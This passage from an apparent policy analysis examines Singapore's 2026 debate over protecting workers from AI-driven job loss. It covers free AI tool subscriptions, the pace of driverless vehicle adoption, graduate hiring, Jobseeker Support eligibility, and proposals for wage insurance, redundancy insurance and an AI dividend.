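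Li defends that link because people who make the effort to enrol will probably use the tools, so the money goes further than it would if every working adult received a subscription. The drawback is that people who find courses hardest to fit in, such as shift workers and parents, may need the help just as much. Li would instead widen access by giving free tools to students from secondary school to the first years of university.

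Another member of parliament, Fadli Fawzi, asked how the government would judge whether the scheme worked. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Complimentary Subscription to Premium AI Tools* (2026) presents the subscriptions as a chance for hands-on practice. Human Resources Online reported that the measures of success include how many people take up a subscription, how they use it and whether they continue after the free period. The ministry may also survey users about their confidence in applying AI at work. These measures would show whether people like the tools, but not whether the tools help them keep their jobs or earn more, and paid subscriptions after the trial would benefit the software company even if workers' pay did not rise.

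### Driverless cars and the pace of change

Wong made his most specific promise about the pace of AI adoption in August 2026. Wong (2026), in *National Day Rally 2026*, said Singapore would expand the use of autonomous vehicles once trials had proved the technology, but that he would not let adoption "run ahead of our ability to retrain and support affected drivers". This promise limits how fast the technology may spread, whereas most of his other commitments only help workers cope with AI's effects.

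He had good reasons to want the vehicles. Bus drivers are becoming harder to recruit, and two-thirds of taxi drivers are already 60 or older. Retirements will therefore offset part of the loss of driving work, although private-hire drivers may be younger. The support for drivers who do not want to retire is more limited than it sounds. A self-employed driver cannot claim Jobseeker Support, and a 62-year-old who finishes a course still has to find an employer willing to hire a beginner.

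Wong drew confidence from the arrival of ride-hailing apps more than ten years earlier, when Singapore let the companies in, set rules for fair competition and helped drivers adjust. The precedent shows that the government can manage a change in the taxi trade. But taxi drivers could adapt to ride-hailing without leaving their occupation because the apps still needed drivers, whereas driverless cars would require many of them to change occupations.

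At a conference held by the bank DBS on 12 October, Wong extended the idea of a manageable pace to the whole economy. *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* (Devaraj, 2026) reports that he described AI spreading at scale over roughly a decade, which would leave time to retrain people and match them to new jobs. The government can enforce that pace more easily on the roads than in offices, because it decides when driverless vehicles may carry passengers, while an accounting firm can buy an AI agent without asking anyone. If competitors abroad move faster, local firms will face pressure to follow, since Wong himself argues that Singapore must stay competitive.

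Tan Su Shan, the bank's chief executive, asked whether Wong's pledge meant taking a harder road, with somewhat slower adoption, when firing thousands of workers and replacing them with AI would be easier. Wong agreed that this approach was harder but said it would last longer, because mass unemployment would provoke a strong backlash against the technology. AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption* (2026) describes the harder road as reskilling every worker and the easier one as replacing them. Wong was not comparing retraining with a guaranteed income.

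He also said that he did not mean "zero retrenchments", and that companies that automate may still dismiss people. Four days earlier, at a Forbes conference, he had said that firms should retrench only as a last resort, pay retrenchment benefits, give workers advance notice and inform the unions, which can then help people retrain and find work.

Advance notice would help workers a good deal, since someone told two months ahead can start looking for another job while still on full pay. The notification rule that took effect in November 2021 required employers with at least ten staff to inform the Ministry of Manpower within five working days after telling the worker, which helps officials respond but gives the worker no extra time. Wong described early warning to workers and unions as something "we ask" of companies.

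### The first rung of the ladder

In the May article, Li welcomed the pledge and named three questions it left open. The first was which kinds of AI Singapore should encourage. Li wants the government to use research funding and university grants to favour tools that make workers more valuable over tools that replace them. Wong had already said in February that the government would guide companies towards AI that enhances human skills.

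The two kinds are hard to tell apart, however. Li treats a diagnostic tool for electricians as a direct substitute for labour and decision support for nurses as a complement. Wong's February example of a complement was a tool that helps aircraft technicians make better diagnoses, which seems similar to the electricians' tool. Whether such a tool replaces people probably depends on how much repair work customers want and how the employer organises that work, so a funding agency could easily guess wrong when it pays for the research.

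Li's second concern was that good AI tools can stop people learning. An analyst who lets AI build every model never learns to tell when a model is wrong. Li therefore wants SkillsFuture certificates to depend on assessed ability, and company training committees to track the skills people gain instead of their attendance. This criticism is fair, because the policy gives people free AI subscriptions for attending courses.

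The third was graduates. A firm whose existing staff become more productive may decide not to hire three new graduates. That can make sense for the firm in any single year, but senior staff start out as juniors, so after a decade the country could run short of them. Li proposed a temporary hiring credit for firms that take on graduates, more internships and traineeships funded jointly by the state and industry, or temporary salary support for people in their first job.

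Wong raised much the same worry at the DBS conference in October, saying that the "bottom rung of the career ladder" might break and that young people might not get enough training. New hires often do the routine work that AI will replace, and they learn from it. He warned companies not to "automate away the learning that comes from it" (CNA, *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder*, 2026). At the September summit he had told employers that they could not expect graduates to be ready for a specific job from day one and had to train them for it themselves.

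Such appeals ask firms to act against their short-term interest. A company that trains juniors pays the full cost, and a competitor can then hire them away, so each firm would prefer that others did the training. Li's hiring credit would give firms a financial incentive, whereas a request from the prime minister relies mostly on goodwill. The government has since begun to consider longer training stints for graduates, CNA reported in November. Until it offers something more, a 24-year-old who cannot find a first job has little support, because the $4,000 credit starts at age 40 and Jobseeker Support is only for people who have lost a job.

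## The 2026 dispute over income protection

At the 2026 May Day rally, Wong said Singapore had Workfare instead of welfare, and Progressive Wages instead of a minimum wage. For people who lose their jobs, he said, "it is not unemployment insurance; but it is Job Seeker Support". By then the head of the NTUC and a well-known economics commentator had argued that Jobseeker Support left out too many of the people AI was likely to hurt. Within a week of the rally, opposition members of parliament were proposing insurance and an annual cash dividend.

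Wong does not seem to have said anything in public about a basic income or an AI dividend. His closest remarks are about welfare in general. In April 2023 he told Parliament that Singapore had no plans to go down the path of welfarism, Kimberly Lim reported in the South China Morning Post. In February 2024 an opposition member, Leong Mun Wai, asked him to consider more permanent schemes in place of temporary ones. "A poorly designed permanent scheme will breed dependencies permanently, forever," Wong replied, according to Malay Mail (2024). He added that the government already ran both permanent and temporary schemes.

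Wong is also willing to give people money without requiring them to work or train. The energy-crisis package he described at the 2026 rally included larger cash payouts and earlier vouchers for households. Devaraj reported that in October Wong promised more support programmes for workers displaced by AI, but did not say what they would be.

### Who the income ceiling leaves out

Mothership's *Labour chief Ng Chee Meng calls to raise income threshold* (2026) reports that Ng, the NTUC's secretary-general, used the budget debate on 25 February to propose raising the income ceiling from $5,000 to the median income of professionals, managers and executives, which was about $7,600 in 2025. The next day, Vikram Khanna, a former associate editor of The Straits Times, made a similar complaint in *Singapore’s AI push needs a defensive shield to protect workers* (2026). He pointed out that a copywriter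 earning $8,000 a month or a financial analyst earning $7,000 would get nothing, although AI threatens both occupations. Ng's proposed ceiling would cover the analyst but not the copywriter.

The problem is clearest among older white-collar workers. The Ministry of Manpower counted about 4,200 retrenched resident PMETs aged 45 to 59 in 2025, up from 3,200 the year before. Only 48.5 per cent were back in work within six months, so nearly 2,200 were not. If only a fifth of the 4,200 qualified for Jobseeker Support, as in 2023 and 2024, more than 3,300 were not eligible.

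The ministry aims the payment at lower- and middle-income workers because they are under most pressure to take the first job on offer. This is partly sensible, since a manager on $9,000 will usually have more savings and a larger retrenchment benefit than a clerk on $3,000. But savings run down, and about half of the older group are still out of work after six months. The earnings ceiling also creates a sudden cut-off. Someone who averaged $5,000 a month can receive $6,000, while someone who averaged $5,100 receives nothing. The ministry could avoid this by reducing the payment gradually as past earnings rise, which would still keep most of the money for poorer applicants.

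The charge that the scheme misses the most exposed workers is only partly right. In his May article in The Straits Times, the economist Li Jia put clerks and junior analysts among those under most pressure, and many of them probably earn less than the $5,000 ceiling. CNA's *Fresh grads taking longer to secure jobs* (2026) reports that the recent fall in re-employment was sharpest among clerical, sales and service workers, people with tertiary education, and people under 30. But the ceiling excludes experienced professionals, who are also exposed. PMETs now make up nine in ten retrenched workers, up from 60 to 70 per cent a decade ago, according to the journalist Ng Wei Kai, even though they are still about six in ten of the workforce. The scheme excludes most older PMETs, so it is badly matched to the people losing their jobs.

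Raising the ceiling alone would do little for professionals. For someone who earned $7,600 a month, $6,000 is about 13 per cent of six months' pay. The government would also have to raise the payment to support a professional through a long job search.

### Wage insurance

Khanna prefers wage insurance, which pays people only after they find new work. A worker who loses a job and takes a lower-paid one receives part of the difference for a limited time. If Singapore paid half the gap for two years, an analyst who lost a $7,000-a-month job and took one at $5,250 would get $875 a month on top of the new salary, or $21,000 in all.

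He relies on research into Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Its wage insurance paid half the difference between old and new wages for up to two years. According to Khanna, the insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points in the two years after job loss, shortened unemployment by about three months, and added more than US$18,000 to earnings over four years. It also paid for itself, because the state spent less on unemployment insurance and collected more tax.

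That last result is the least likely to carry over to Singapore, which has no unemployment insurance payments to save. If an analyst on $7,000 finds work three months sooner, the government saves nothing on Jobseeker Support, because the analyst was never eligible. Nearly all the return would have to come from income tax, and Singapore taxes middle incomes lightly. The effect on employment could well carry over, since being paid half the wage gap is an incentive anywhere. But American workers displaced by trade may respond differently from bank staff and programmers in Singapore, whose next employer may be using the same AI tools.

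Pay cuts may also be less common in Singapore than Khanna implies. He cites research in which displaced workers earn 33 per cent less on average in their new jobs. AsiaOne's *MOM reviewing worker support measures as retrenchments hit highest level since 2020* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, who became acting manpower minister in July, told Parliament on 6 October that six in ten retrenched workers who returned to work earned more than before. Among those who earned less, the median cut was about 25 per cent. These figures exclude people who have not found work, so they make job loss look milder than it is. But they suggest that wage insurance would help at most four in ten of the people who find new jobs.

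This would make it fairly cheap. If retrenchments continued for a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, they would total about 19,000. Suppose 70 per cent of those workers found work within a year, 40 per cent of those who did took a pay cut, and the typical cut was a quarter of a $7,600 monthly salary. Paying half the gap for two years would then cost a little over $120 million for each year's retrenched workers. The cost could be much higher if the scheme covered other kinds of involuntary job loss, or if it led more people to accept lower pay, which is part of its purpose.

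Wage insurance conflicts with the official purpose of Jobseeker Support. The ministry wants people to wait for a job that fits, but wage insurance rewards them for taking a lower-paid one sooner. The quicker job may be the right choice for the 50-year-old software engineer in Khanna's example, who has a large mortgage and dependants. A 30-year-old could lose more by taking a lower-paid job. Some employers might also offer lower pay, knowing the state would make up part of the difference.

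Still, this proposal should worry Wong least. Only people who work can collect it, so it does not pay anyone to stay unemployed, and Workfare already tops up low wages on much the same principle. But it does nothing for people who cannot find any job, who need help most.

### Redundancy insurance and an AI dividend

Andre Low of the opposition Workers' Party is a Non-Constituency MP, a seat reserved for opposition candidates who came close to winning. He proposed redundancy insurance, which would entitle workers to a payout if they lost their jobs. It would have no income ceiling and its payouts would not taper, according to *Parliament supports motion on ‘no jobless growth’ amid AI disruption* (Koh and Goh, 2026). Jobseeker Support payments halve by the fourth month, so a level payout would help most in the later months, when savings are running out. The Workers' Party had published a detailed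 paper on the idea in November 2016, with payouts for up to six months (Mothership, 2024).

Workers, employers or both usually fund insurance through premiums, which weakens the case for an income ceiling. When taxpayers fund a benefit, it makes sense to focus on people with the least to fall back on. But a manager who has paid premiums for 20 years would be claiming from a fund they paid into rather than relying on other taxpayers. The ministry's standing objection is that employers would recover their share by paying lower wages. If so, workers would bear the full cost of their cover, though many might still think it worthwhile.

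Gerald Giam, also of the Workers' Party, proposed a "national AI equity fund" that would pay every adult citizen $500 a year, rising over time, from the gains of companies that profit heavily from AI. Khanna's "digital dividend" is a looser version of the same idea, funded by taxes on automation, a share of corporate AI profits or levies on AI platforms. He argues that the public should get a return because AI rests on decades of collective knowledge and publicly funded research. He compares the dividend to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a share of oil revenue each year.

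Alaska's oil cannot move to another state, but many of the largest AI profits belong to foreign companies that Singapore is trying to attract, and they can book those profits elsewhere. The government is also subsidising AI adoption. Khanna himself notes that companies can deduct 400 per cent of their AI spending, up to $50,000 a year, in 2027 and 2028. Taxing automation at the same time would be awkward, although a government could reasonably subsidise small firms learning to use AI while taxing very large profits from it.

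Singapore has a little under three million adult citizens, so a $500 dividend would cost roughly $1.4 billion a year, more than ten times the estimate for wage insurance above. Most of the money would go to people who still had their jobs. The dividend would be very weak protection against losing a salary, since $500 is a third of one month's Jobseeker Support at the highest rate. It makes more sense as a way of sharing wealth if profits grow and jobs do not. Giam called it "modest by design" and said it was not meant to replace income.

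The table shows what each idea would mean for an analyst who earned $7,000 a month, was out of work for six months and then took a job paying $5,250.

| Scheme | When it pays | What the analyst would get |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker Support as it stands | While out of work and searching | Nothing |
| Ng Chee Meng's $7,600 ceiling | While out of work and searching | $6,000 at current rates |
| Low's redundancy insurance | After losing the job | A level payout; the amount depends on the formula |
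| Khanna's wage insurance, at half the gap for two years | After taking the lower-paid job | $21,000 |
| Giam's dividend | Every year, job or no job | $500 a year |

### The motion of May 2026

The dispute came before Parliament on 5 and 6 May, when Ng Chee Meng moved that Singapore should have no jobless growth in the AI transition. Twenty-four members spoke over seven hours, and the House backed the motion unanimously. Members could easily agree on it because it committed the government to fairness and opportunity in general without requiring any particular payment.

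Ng Chee Meng again asked for a ceiling closer to median PME pay, and Tan See Leng, then manpower minister, agreed to study it. But Tan said the suggestions from Low and Giam treated Singaporeans as "essentially passive passengers in the AI transition". He added that payouts would not be enough if workers were shut out of the economy, and that the surplus from AI would be better spent on raising people's skills. Koh and Goh report that Low and Giam disagreed with this account of their proposals.

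They had good reason to. Half of Giam's fund was a scheme that would have moved training from classrooms to workplaces, under employers' direction. Low's insurance would pay people who had been working until their employer let them go. Tan is right that money cannot replace a place in the economy, but neither man had proposed redistribution alone. A dividend of less than $42 a month is also unlikely to make people passive.

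Lau (2026), then a minister of state, made the government's case in *Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau for Parliamentary Motion*, saying the best protection was "not only redistribution after disruption" but also shaping how the gains arise. She expected companies that benefit from AI to retrain and redeploy staff before retrenching anyone. Sanjeev Tiwari, a union leader and nominated member, wanted to make retraining and redeployment plans compulsory wherever AI eliminates roles. Lau said the government would not try to secure good outcomes through legislation, but would review public support for firms that persistently fell short.

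Her main example was PSA, which had moved more than 2,000 workers into higher-skilled roles. PSA had jobs for them because it was also handling record cargo volumes and hiring thousands more people. A firm that automates while its business is flat has far fewer jobs to offer, and its workers are the ones who would need a payment.

Income support and retraining compete for the same budget, and a generous payment may lead some people to put off both work and study. In most other respects they depend on each other. The government already pays a training allowance because people with families cannot study for months without income. Ng Wei Kai reports Lau's observation that most employers who hire from another sector now want people to retrain before they start. If so, more workers will have to train without a salary. About half of those who finish a Career Transition Programme do not quickly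 find a new role, and they need something to live on after the course ends. The dividend is the only proposal that really competes with training, because it spends so much on people who have lost nothing.

### The labour figures and the November review

The critics' case grew stronger in the second half of the year. The share of retrenched residents who returned to work within six months fell from 60.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 54.9 per cent in the second. Over the same period, retrenchments rose from 3,830 to 4,620, or about two for every 1,000 employees, and then to a preliminary 4,800 in the third quarter. A decade ago, 64.6 per cent of retrenched workers had a new job within six months and 77.9 per cent within a year. The one-year figure is now 69.8 per cent.

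The rate may yet fall below its second-quarter level. The ministry published the second-quarter figure on 21 September, so the people it covers must have lost their jobs by March. It excludes most of those retrenched in the larger waves since then.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to this. The ministry blames business reorganisation and restructuring in sectors such as manufacturing, information and communications, and financial services. AsiaOne reported that the ministry's surveys found only a small minority of firms adopting AI had cut headcount, while more had created roles or redesigned jobs. In an interview published on 13 November, Lau attributed most of the restructuring to changing tariffs and the conflict in the Middle East. She said AI was not yet displacing workers, but some firms were hiring more slowly while they tried it out.

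Slower hiring could do a lot of harm without appearing in the retrenchment count or in a survey of job cuts. People would take longer to find work, and the figures show that they are, although a weak economy would have the same effect. Lau also said that many of the vacancies in the healthy headline figures are in construction and marine work, which foreign workers usually fill. Those figures are therefore less reassuring for a retrenched accountant. Overall unemployment is still low, and about eight in ten retrenched PMETs find work within two years. Singapore therefore does not yet have the high structural unemployment that Tharman Shanmugaratnam, then a senior minister, named in 2020 as a reason to consider unemployment benefits.

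In August 2025, before this year's figures, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said the government was studying broader help for displaced workers, including those in PME roles that AI may replace, according to CNA's *Singapore studying broader ways to help workers 'bounce back' after job loss* (2025). Lau went further in her November interviews, saying that more people might qualify for Jobseeker Support and receive it for longer, that help for middle-income PMETs would have to improve, and that the ministry might remove age limits on some schemes. She wanted to adjust existing schemes and avoid "another list of new schemes and acronyms", which makes a separate wage or redundancy insurance scheme unlikely for now.

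Part of the review concerns employers. Lau told Parliament that 88 per cent of them follow the official advice to pay retrenchment benefits. Only about one in five of the others blamed financial difficulty; the rest gave reasons such as having helped workers in a different way. Penalties are under consideration for firms that can afford to pay but refuse. They would help some professionals excluded by the income ceiling, at no cost to the budget.

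Lau repeated the old caution that generous help can keep people out of work longer. The scheme's results show little sign of that so far. EconoTimes' *Singapore Weighs Longer Jobless Aid as Re-employment Slows* (2026) reports that the scheme had supported 5,700 people by the end of July. About two-thirds found new roles within six months of joining, after four months on average. The ministry says it is too early to judge the scheme's effect. The payments are also too small to show how people would behave if they received much more.

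Lau said in mid-November that details would come soon, according to *Jobseeker support measures must evolve with workers' needs* (Zaidi, 2026). By early December the government had not announced a new ceiling, a larger payment or a starting date.
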